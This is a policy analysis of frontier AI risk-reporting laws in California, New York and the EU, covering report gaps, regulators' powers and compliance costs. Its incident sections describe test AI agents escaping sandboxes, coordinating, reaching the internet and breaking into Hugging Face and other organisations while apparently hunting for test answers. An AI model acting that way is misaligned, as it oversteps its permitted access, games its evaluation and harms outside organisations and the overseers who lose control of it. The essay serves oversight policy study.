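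Google faced a similar complaint that month over Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. An updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, when The Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that Gemini 3 Pro's evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

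A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If so, users had a new frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to an assessment of the previous one. Given Google's later answer, it may have tested the model properly, but readers had no way to tell.

Selective reporting can make even a poor set of results look good. Suppose each test of a dangerous model has a 30% chance of wrongly suggesting that it is safe. If a developer runs five independent tests, there is about an 83% chance that at least one will wrongly suggest this. A report that described only that test could be completely accurate about it.

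The best protection is a list of every test the developer planned and ran, including those it abandoned. The EU's Model Report comes closer to this than the state transparency reports because it has to include all relevant results. Developers have some justification for objecting to rules that fix the tests in advance. Anthropic stopped using pre-specified evaluations in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed frequently, and an outdated test can be as misleading as one chosen to give a favorable result. A developer could still change its tests and report which ones it had replaced and why.

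### Summaries that leave out doubts

The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card says that the company is treating the model as highly capable in cybersecurity and activating the associated safeguards. It also says that OpenAI is unsure whether the model reached the threshold, which makes the company look cautious. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledges much later in the document that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. An official who read only the introduction could assume that all the required safeguards were in place.

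A suspicious reader of a public system card can search it for qualifications, but officials who receive a confidential internal-use summary have no fuller document to check. If the developer's staff wrote ten pages about why a conclusion might be wrong and the summary reduced them to "we judge the risk to be low", officials would probably never learn that those pages existed.

An employee might tell officials if a summary misrepresents the full assessment. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that staff can report a large developer that makes false or misleading statements about its framework or does not follow it. SB 53 also protects employees who assess and manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn about catastrophic risks. These protections help only if the employee has seen both the full assessment and the summary, and is willing to come forward.

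Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its Risk Reports, by reviewers who would see almost everything and could publish their disagreements. Williams and Freund note that the policy required this review only under narrow conditions. In April 2026 Anthropic also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request a review.

A summary can usually include the strongest reason for doubting the conclusion, even though, as developers reasonably point out, it has to leave things out and some details would help attackers. Stating that reason takes only a sentence and rarely requires revealing anything dangerous.

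### Reports that arrive late or say little

An accurate report can be out of date by the time an official reads it. Since July 2026, Anthropic's Risk Reports have covered its models and activities up to a date that can be 30 days before publication. If a report covered the period to January 1 and came out on January 31, a change on January 2 might not appear in a Risk Report until the end of July. The company could describe the change sooner in a system card or an extra update. Anthropic says the earlier cut-off makes thorough reports easier to produce, because staff do not have to add last-minute developments.

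Delays have been common with voluntary promises. xAI published a complete framework six months after the deadline it had accepted at an AI summit in Seoul. Anthropic once finished a set of evaluations three days late. That delay hardly mattered, but Anthropic responded by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. Officials therefore face a choice between frequent reports and careful ones.

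A report may arrive on time and still contain very little. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match the industry's best practices. A two-page summary could meet the deadline and mention every required subject. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California must still make as it implements the law.

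Independent graders have found large gaps in the safety frameworks that companies publish. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Few companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or named the capabilities at which they would stop development. The scale was demanding, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so most of the companies could have improved substantially by adopting each other's practices.

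The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, had a panel of experts grade eight companies for the Winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. The panel used 35 indicators covering both the companies' documents and their conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+.

The average score in the *Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed some questions and included different companies, so the fall does not prove that individual developers became more secretive.

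These grades mostly measure what companies write. A company could score well for a detailed framework that it ignores, or score badly despite testing its models carefully. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that 12 companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025 but that outside assessments of whether companies followed them remained limited.

### Evidence from hiring software and social media

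Two older disclosure laws have left companies to decide whether and how to report. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for race and sex bias, and to post a summary of the results. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and in practice each employer decides whether its own tool does.

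For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for the required documents at 391 employers. They found that 18 employers, fewer than 5%, had posted audits, and 13 had posted notices telling applicants about the tools. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because some may not have used such a tool and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The investigators could not distinguish these cases from violations from outside the companies.

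The comparison with the New York City law is weak for models that companies release. Very few companies develop frontier models, the computation threshold is much more definite than the law's "substantially assists", and officials will notice if a well-known model appears without a transparency report. The comparison is much stronger for models that stay inside the company, because officials have no list of them and cannot tell what a missing summary means. The New York City law also had the advantage that its auditors calculate a standard measure of how often a tool selects people from different groups, while frontier developers have no equivalent measure of catastrophic risk.

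The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer parallel. It requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year how their services contribute to harms such as the spread of illegal content, threats to elections and damage to children's wellbeing. The platforms send their assessments to the regulator, pay for independent audits, and later publish a version of the assessments. The first assessments were due in August 2023, and the published versions appeared about 15 months later, around November 2024.

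In 2025 the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of civil society organisations, published an analysis of that first round. The coalition found that platforms concentrated on harmful posts by users and said much less about risks from the design of their own services, such as the systems that recommend posts. The reports also contained little data to show whether the platforms' safeguards worked. The analysis was a critical reading by advocacy groups, with no numerical score, and it covered only the public versions of the reports, which may have been worse than the confidential ones.

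The pattern still resembles the gaps in frontier AI reports, where developers describe their safeguards more readily than they demonstrate how well they work. The problems are also discouraging because they appeared under a law with yearly audits and a regulator that received the full documents. Outsiders can check a social media platform more easily than a frontier model, since they can see harmful posts every day and compare them with the company's claims. Nobody can check a forecast about engineered pandemics this way. But these were the platforms' first attempts, and their later reports may improve as the regulator asks questions.

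### What the ban on false statements would catch

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they have followed their frameworks. The word "materially" limits the ban to statements important enough to affect a reader's judgement. A statement that is literally true but creates a false impression could count as misleading. The ban should also apply to confidential summaries, because its wording is not limited to public documents.

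The law makes an exception for statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances", as quoted in the guide *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. An analysis by the California Assembly lists this exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill. The developer has to meet both conditions, so the exception does not cover an honest belief that no sensible developer would have held, or a plausible statement that the company knew was false.

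The exception makes sense because the science is uncertain and developers will sometimes be wrong. Without it, a company that honestly called a risk "low" could face a penalty whenever later evidence suggested the risk was higher. But many of the possible flaws in an assessment involve judgements that a company could plausibly defend.

| Failure | When the ban would probably apply | When it probably would not |
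|---|---|---|
| Moved threshold | The company hides the change or gives a reason it knows is false | It publishes the new threshold and its real reason |
| Disputed requirement | It claims to have followed its framework although its own staff concluded that it had not | It relies on an honest and reasonable reading of unclear wording |
| Omitted harm | It says it found no catastrophic risk without revealing that it skipped a major category | It lists the harms it examined |
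| Weak elicitation | It says it brought out the model's full abilities and knows that it did not | It reports a low score and describes its methods |
| Selected tests | It hides alarming results and presents the rest as complete | It chooses weak tests that it reasonably considers suitable |
| Omitted doubt | It expresses confidence that its internal documents contradict | It shortens the analysis without changing the overall impression |
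| Late or thin report | It describes old results as current | It says very little, all of it true |

The outcome of most of these cases depends on what the company knew, and the evidence of that is inside the company. Employees, internal messages and draft reports would probably matter more than the published assessment.

A developer that avoids liability under the false-statement rule may still have broken another part of the law. California's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) treats a large developer's failure to follow its own framework as a separate violation, alongside failing to publish or send a required document. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, if a court decided that OpenAI's framework had required the missing safeguards, the company could argue that its claim to have complied was honest and reasonable. But the exception for honest and reasonable statements would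 not directly excuse a failure to apply the safeguards.

The ban on misleading statements could also lead companies to say less, since prosecutors can challenge fewer statements in a vague report. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated this risk. One thought the ban would do more good than harm as long as the law also made companies disclose enough detail about catastrophic risk. Another pointed out that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject. The ban's effect therefore depends on how much detail California requires.

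## What officials can do with the reports they receive

A warning in a risk assessment helps only if an official reads it, understands it and can respond. Suppose a developer tells officials that an unreleased model has twice escaped from its sandbox, the isolated computer environment where the company tests it. An EU official might be able to demand more documents and test the model, while a California official could do little more than ask the company about it.

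### California's emergency agency

California's reports go to Cal OES, which is best known for coordinating the response to wildfires and earthquakes. Cal OES lists its portal for AI reports under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, so the first people to read about the escape may well understand it, but they may find it harder to judge a claim about virology. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal, so the agency can learn of events that a developer missed or kept quiet.

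The portal's page gives no staff numbers or budget for this work. One contributor to the Carnegie report now works at the agency, but a single appointment is weak evidence of its overall expertise. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information by urgency among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports and, from 2027, to give the legislature and governor a yearly anonymised summary of them. The law gives the agency no express power to demand the full assessment behind an internal-use summary, order another test or delay a release. Cal OES could not compel the company to answer questions about the sandbox.

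The attorney general enforces SB 53 and can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists failing to report an incident among the violations. An escape from a sandbox is not itself a violation, however worrying it is, so a developer that reported one honestly and had followed its own safety framework would face no penalty under SB 53.

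### New York's new office

In New York, the reports will go to DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Unlike Cal OES, DIGIT will also oversee enforcement of the law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Its staff might therefore notice a pattern across several filings and pursue it themselves. The law takes effect in January 2027, so nobody can yet judge how well this works.

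The Paypers reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The article gives no budget or staff numbers for DIGIT itself. Reviewing the frameworks is the easier part of the job, since anyone can read them. To investigate the sandbox escape, the centre would need access to the confidential summary and probably the model.

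Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that these penalties are lower than those in the first version of the law. The state can also act against a company that fails to register, though a spokesperson declined to explain how.

DIGIT may hear less from employees than California does. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protections, probably because New York's general protections may already cover these employees.

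### Sharing reports between states

Because DIGIT can share internal-use summaries with other government bodies, it could be useful well beyond New York. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using a platform that financial regulators already have to send information securely between states. A state with no frontier AI law could then learn about the escape, even though the developer had no duty to inform that state.

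This would also partly make up for California's narrower sharing rules, because most large developers will probably have to file in both states. But each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and other states may have weaker exemptions from public-records requests. A developer that expected 20 states to read its summary might write a vaguer one. New York could reduce this problem by sharing only with states that agree to equivalent confidentiality rules.

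### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has much stronger powers, which took effect on August 2, 2026. It can begin with a request for information, which must state the legal basis, what the company has to provide, the deadline, and the possible fines for a misleading answer. If the answer is inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models that stay inside a company, so the office might have to establish that it does before it could investigate the sandbox escape.

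EU fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million. In California, a $1 million penalty would be 0.005% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, though the state can seek a penalty for each violation.

| | California | New York | EU |
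|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives confidential reports | Cal OES | DIGIT | AI Office |
| Can officials demand more information? | The attorney general can, by subpoena | DIGIT can consider additional reporting requirements | Yes, with fines for ignoring a request |
| Can officials test the model without the company's consent? | No express power | No express power | Yes |
| Can officials restrict the model? | Not under SB 53, though a court might order changes in a lawsuit | No express power | Yes, in serious cases |
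| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's briefing on the office dates them to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he may know better when the requests arrived.

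One set of requests covered the safety and security of models, evaluations by independent outsiders, and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission did not publicly name the recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set, on copyright and transparency, went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office.

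The documents were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. A model provider that ignores such a request risks a fine, according to Mondaq, although a company can ignore a "simple" request under the separate rules for AI systems built on top of models.

Mondaq reports no evaluation, corrective measure or fine resulting from the first requests, though it expects more requests and some evaluations. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build products on other companies' models. Those businesses may notice problems that the developer left out of its Model Report. The office needs staff to read all this material, but Mondaq gives no figure for how many it has.

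### What examiners find that readers miss

New York's financial regulator already oversees mandatory risk assessments for cybersecurity. Its regulation requires the firms it supervises to assess the risks to their information systems, review the assessment at least once a year, and update it when their business or technology changes materially. The regulator's staff also examine and investigate these firms, so they can compare an assessment with the systems it describes.

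Officials have often found the assessments inadequate. On September 10, 2026, the department published guidance listing five common kinds of deficiency that it said had contributed to inadequate cybersecurity programmes. Mondaq's summary describes each one. A frontier developer's assessment could easily have similar gaps.

| Gap in financial firms' assessments | A similar gap at a frontier developer |
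|---|---|
| An outdated or incomplete list of systems, data and suppliers | A model in internal use that appears in no assessment |
| Inconsistent methods, such as failing to check whether controls work or to separate the risk before and after them | A rating of "low" that depends on safeguards nobody has tested |
| Little attention to new threats or to connections between systems | Tests of single agents that ignore what hundreds could do together |
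| Nobody responsible for a risk, or no update after a material change | An assessment of an older and less capable version |
| Security measures that do not follow from the assessment | A sandbox with the same weakness that testers recorded months earlier |

An official who read only the assessment would miss most of these gaps. The regulator could identify them because it can do much more than receive documents. Neither Cal OES nor DIGIT has comparable powers to examine frontier developers under the new laws.

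The guidance does not show how common each gap is. Financial firms also have less excuse for a weak method, because they can learn from far more past cyberattacks than AI developers can from past catastrophes. Frontier developers may employ better technical staff, but they could still forget to update a document.

The guidance recommends that firms keep a register of risks and link each one to the control that reduces it. DIGIT, which is part of the same department, could ask frontier developers to do this too. An official could then look up the sandbox escape and see what the company had changed, who had approved the change, and whether anyone had tested it.

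### What officials knew about the incidents of 2026

The law did not require a report of the most serious known incident of 2026, so the incident offers little support for supporters' claim that reporting duties keep officials informed.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. According to Narayan, most of the agents ran on a research model that the public had never used, and the company had turned off safeguards that would normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

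IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face investigators recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and 13. The investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. The agents read five customer datasets whose names and files suggested links to hacking tests, and Hugging Face reported no effect on its customers' other models or data.

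Hugging Face learned of the attack before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company found on July 20 that its agents had probably been responsible. It announced this the next day, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A strict reporting deadline would not have helped officials before July 20, since a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

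| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 9 to 13 | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
| Claude models break into three organisations | During tests dating back to April | No date in press reports | July 30 |
| OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian government health statistics portal | June | No date in press reports | No date in press reports |

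*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) gives the dates for Anthropic, and *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) describes the Australian incident. Neither account gives the date when the company told a government, and the Associated Press and IBTimes UK do not give one for Hugging Face. Without those dates, nobody can calculate how long the companies knew about the incidents before officials did.

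California said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, and the attack did not qualify because nobody was hurt. New York's law had not yet taken effect.

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad duty in American law to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks, but a developer whose model does something alarming in a test may not have to disclose it.

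The EU code gives signatories five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, so a signatory that discovered the attack on July 20 would have had until July 25 to report it. It is uncertain whether this duty applied to an unreleased research model, and the AI Office could not yet impose fines.

OpenAI has since acknowledged the gap in California's law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the company promised to err on the side of transparency even when it was unsure an incident mattered. The article adds that AI companies often disclosed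 such escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers found them.

### Whether a risk report gave warning

None of the press accounts of the Hugging Face attack mentions a risk assessment that had warned officials of such an escape. OpenAI had warned in general terms, and according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, California notes in its complaint that the company had discussed the danger of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. But an official who read that a model was highly capable at hacking would not have learned that the company's own sandbox might fail.

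OpenAI had some of the relevant information. After the attack, the company admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A candid assessment of internal use would have mentioned this, perhaps in only a sentence, and Cal OES would have known what to ask about.

OpenAI may have sent Cal OES such a warning, but internal-use summaries are confidential, so the public can't know whether it did or what change to the rules would have helped. If Cal OES received a warning and could do nothing with it, California would need to give the agency more power. If the summary left the problem out, the state would need to require fuller summaries. If the company decided that testing a model did not count as using it and never assessed the risk, the state would need to define "internal use."

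Cal OES could answer part of this question without revealing anything dangerous by publishing how many summaries it received before July, how many covered escapes from testing environments, and how often its staff asked the developer a follow-up question.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California learned more about OpenAI's incidents by investigating. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an inquiry in September, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). His office subpoenaed the company in October and sued it on November 16.

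The complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported 27 such incidents. The incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. On September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped and contacted an outside chatbot. The company allegedly noticed within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before staff intervened.

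The lawsuit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Both claims rest on laws that apply to businesses of every kind. The first claim partly overlaps with SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but it also lets the state challenge the testing itself.

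California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by the number of consumers misled. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

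An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, thinks the lawsuit could also produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence. If the parties settle early, much of that evidence may never become public.

OpenAI rejects the state's account and says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It denies obstructing the investigation and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times. It also says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

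The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in a passage quoted in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). If he is right, a competent risk assessment should have identified the danger beforehand. But the complaint also alleges that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been transparent. After ten months of SB 53, the attorney general still felt unable to say how many incidents the San Francisco company had had.

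Other governments have even less information. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Myrow reports that these states also told the company to preserve its records of the attack. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry, but such inquiries can take years. A better reporting duty would give officials the basic facts without a subpoena, so they could save their investigators for cases where a company's account looked wrong.

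### Testing that depends on consent

Officials rely less on a company's account if they can test its models themselves. A government tester can attack the sandbox, try different prompts and look at failures that a summary would leave out. The UK AI Security Institute has done this with unreleased models, but companies choose whether to provide them.

In September 2026 the institute lost access to several of them. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without letting the institute test it first, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model.

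The institute then reportedly missed three more models on September 22, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro cites a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies". Neither company had responded to ITPro before publication.

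The institute kept some of its access. It had tested OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, before release, and said it was still working closely with both companies. It could also test the other models once customers had them, but their safeguards would then be in place, and any warning would come after release.

American testing is voluntary too, since the executive order of June 2026 only invites developers to submit their models. Companies have some good reasons to accept, because government testers may know about secret threats and a company that refuses may seem to be hiding something. Still, a developer that expects an embarrassing result has the strongest reason to decline, so voluntary testing is least dependable for the models officials most need to see. British officials have the added problem that a company willing to lend them a model may have to consider its own government's wishes.

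## What the duty costs developers in money, time and secrets

A company that gives officials access to an unreleased model gives up some staff time and secrecy. A reporting duty requires both from every large developer, and it could also delay releases if writing the reports took longer than doing the work they describe. Supporters think these burdens are small. They argue mostly from draft rules and related laws, because developers rarely publish what they spend on compliance.

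### Estimates of the work

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported what SB 53 would cost the state but gave no figure for developers. The state Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants under an earlier version of the bill, which sent incident reports to the attorney general instead of Cal OES.

The US Commerce Department did give one, in a rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to carry out the reporting part of Executive Order 14110. Every quarter, a company would have reported any training run above 10^26 operations or any very large computing cluster that it planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, including some about safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

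The department estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. That would be 333 hours each for 15 companies, or about two months of one person's time, and 1,000 hours each for five. The rule lost its basis when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so nobody found out which figure was closer.

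The trade association CCIA (2024), which represents computer, internet and telecommunications companies, replied that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, but gave no estimate of its own. It asked for one or two reports a year instead of four, 60 days to answer questions, and permission to file a short statement when nothing had changed.

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) ran a check by asking three language models to act as a compliance officer and estimate the first year's work under the Commerce rule. They gave 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. He later did a similar exercise for New York's RAISE Act in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), where the estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each year after that.

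A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so even the highest answer is less than the work of one and a half people. But a chatbot's guess is poor evidence of what a company would spend. Rinehart also used a draft that required regular outside audits, which New York's final law does not.

Official estimates can be badly wrong too. Rinehart recounts that in 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 paperwork estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

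Some European figures look much more alarming. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. Germany's Federal Statistical Office expected compliance for a "high-risk" system to cost roughly $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year afterwards, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*.

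These figures are of little use for estimating the burden on frontier models. The Act's high-risk rules cover uses such as screening job applicants, and a fixed cost can easily be a large share of the budget for a system that is cheap to build. €400,000 would be 0.02% of the cost of a €2 billion frontier model.

### Testing costs more than reporting

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is more useful because it estimates costs per model and separates testing costs from documentation costs. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it assumes a total investment of about €2 billion.

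| Extra work for one model | Estimated cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by the company's own staff | €644,000 | 0.03% |
| Tests by outsiders | €410,000 | 0.02% |
| Technical documents and quality management | €360,000 | 0.02% |
| Total | About €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society assumed that the company would hire five extra people at San Francisco salaries for just over five months, fail its first outside evaluation and pay for a second. For a model a hundred times smaller, the total cost fell to about €820,000, but its share of the investment rose to 1.34% because the investment was much smaller.

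The organisation was arguing for stricter rules at the time, so it had a reason to want a low number. It also based the estimate on a European Parliament draft that differs from the final Act, and it described its method as back-of-the-envelope. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would still be only 0.7% of the investment.

The Future Society excluded testing that companies already did voluntarily, which is the right way to estimate what a law adds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* points out that a developer that already publishes its risk assessments in system cards has done most of the work for its transparency reports under SB 53. The developer would still need lawyers to check its statements, staff to track deadlines in several states, and someone on call to report an incident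 within 72 hours.

A developer that had hardly tested its models would have to pay for testing as well as for the risk assessment itself. The duty would therefore be most expensive for these developers, whose models are also the ones officials know least about.

If compliance cost a large developer $5 million a year, for example, that money would pay for 20 people at $250,000 each, far more than any of the estimates above suggest.

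| Yearly revenue | $5 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $500 million | 1% |
| $2 billion | 0.25% |
| $40 billion | 0.0125% |

The company at the threshold pays 80 times as large a share of its revenue as the company earning $40 billion. Almost all of that cost begins when it crosses the threshold, because a developer with $499 million in revenue has very few duties. One percent of revenue could matter to a company that is losing money. That expense is less likely to determine whether the company trains a frontier model, since on The Future Society's figures the model itself would cost several times the company's annual revenue.

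### Release dates and the pauses of 2026

Delay could cost far more than paperwork. If a new model would bring in an extra $2 billion a year, releasing it four weeks late would cost about $150 million in sales, or 30 times the $5 million in the example. Models also become outdated quickly, so the company may never recover those sales.

SB 53 does not require a company to delay a release, because the company can publish its transparency report the same day. Releases continued after the law took effect in January 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 between June and September.

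One could also look for an effect by counting how often the lead in AI capability changed hands before and after January 2026. A steady or rising count would somewhat reassure people who fear that regulation will freeze competition, but it would not show what would have happened without the law. If SB 53 delayed every large developer by a month, they would still overtake each other in the same order. Extra computing power might also have sped up releases by more than the law slowed them. The count also depends heavily on the choice of ranking, since one company may lead in programming while another leads in mathematics.

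Comparing developers before and after January 2026 is also unreliable, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and companies had three months to prepare for SB 53 after Governor Newsom signed it. A fair comparison would need similar developers that no such law covered. The best candidates are Chinese developers, which differ from American companies in many other ways.

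Some projects slowed down in 2026, but the reporting laws did not require it. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI temporarily paused part of its work on frontier models. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, reports that on August 18 the company said it had strengthened containment, expanded monitoring and slowed some training while it checked whether its safeguards worked. Anthropic voluntarily withheld Mythos from general release. The government forced Anthropic to cut off access to its latest models in June, but it used export controls rather than the reporting laws.

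Risk assessments seem to have influenced Anthropic more than OpenAI. Anthropic held Mythos back because of its hacking ability, which is what a capability test is meant to reveal. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company also set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's alignment before letting staff use it widely. OpenAI slowed down after a real attack on another company. A good assessment might have led it to do so before July.

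A reporting duty can slow companies down. If it makes them assess their models more carefully, some will find problems and choose to delay release. Critics can fairly count that delay as a cost of the law. Supporters can answer that the company waited because it had learned something, which is one of the main reasons to have the duty.

### Why environmental reviews take years

In the United States, a duty to provide information has led to long delays under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970. The Act requires a federal agency to publish an environmental impact statement before it approves a major project, such as a highway or pipeline, that could significantly affect the environment. The Supreme Court has held that the agency only has to consider the effects and may still approve a harmful project.

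These statements nevertheless became very slow to complete. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the process, found that decisions issued between 2010 and 2018 came an average of 4.5 years after the announcement. The average final statement ran to more than 600 pages. The process has since become faster. The council later put the median for statements completed in 2024 at about 2.2 years, though a median doesn't reflect how long the slowest cases took. Congress set a general limit of two years in 2023.

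Lawsuits cause part of the delay. An opponent of a pipeline can argue in court that the agency overlooked some effect, and a judge who agrees can suspend the approval until the agency fixes the statement. Agencies protect themselves by studying everything an opponent might raise. Staff shortages and disputes between agencies also slow the work. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies, and said that judges need not always undo an approval because the statement is flawed.

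A wait of even two years would transform the AI industry. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 5.5 in 16 months.

SB 53 avoids the main causes of this problem. Developers don't need a permit, so a court that finds a report inadequate has no approval to suspend. Only the attorney general can enforce the reporting requirements (McGuireWoods, 2025), and the law's remedy is a civil penalty. A rival or campaign group can't use those requirements to block a release over an omission in a system card. The law also has no public comment period.

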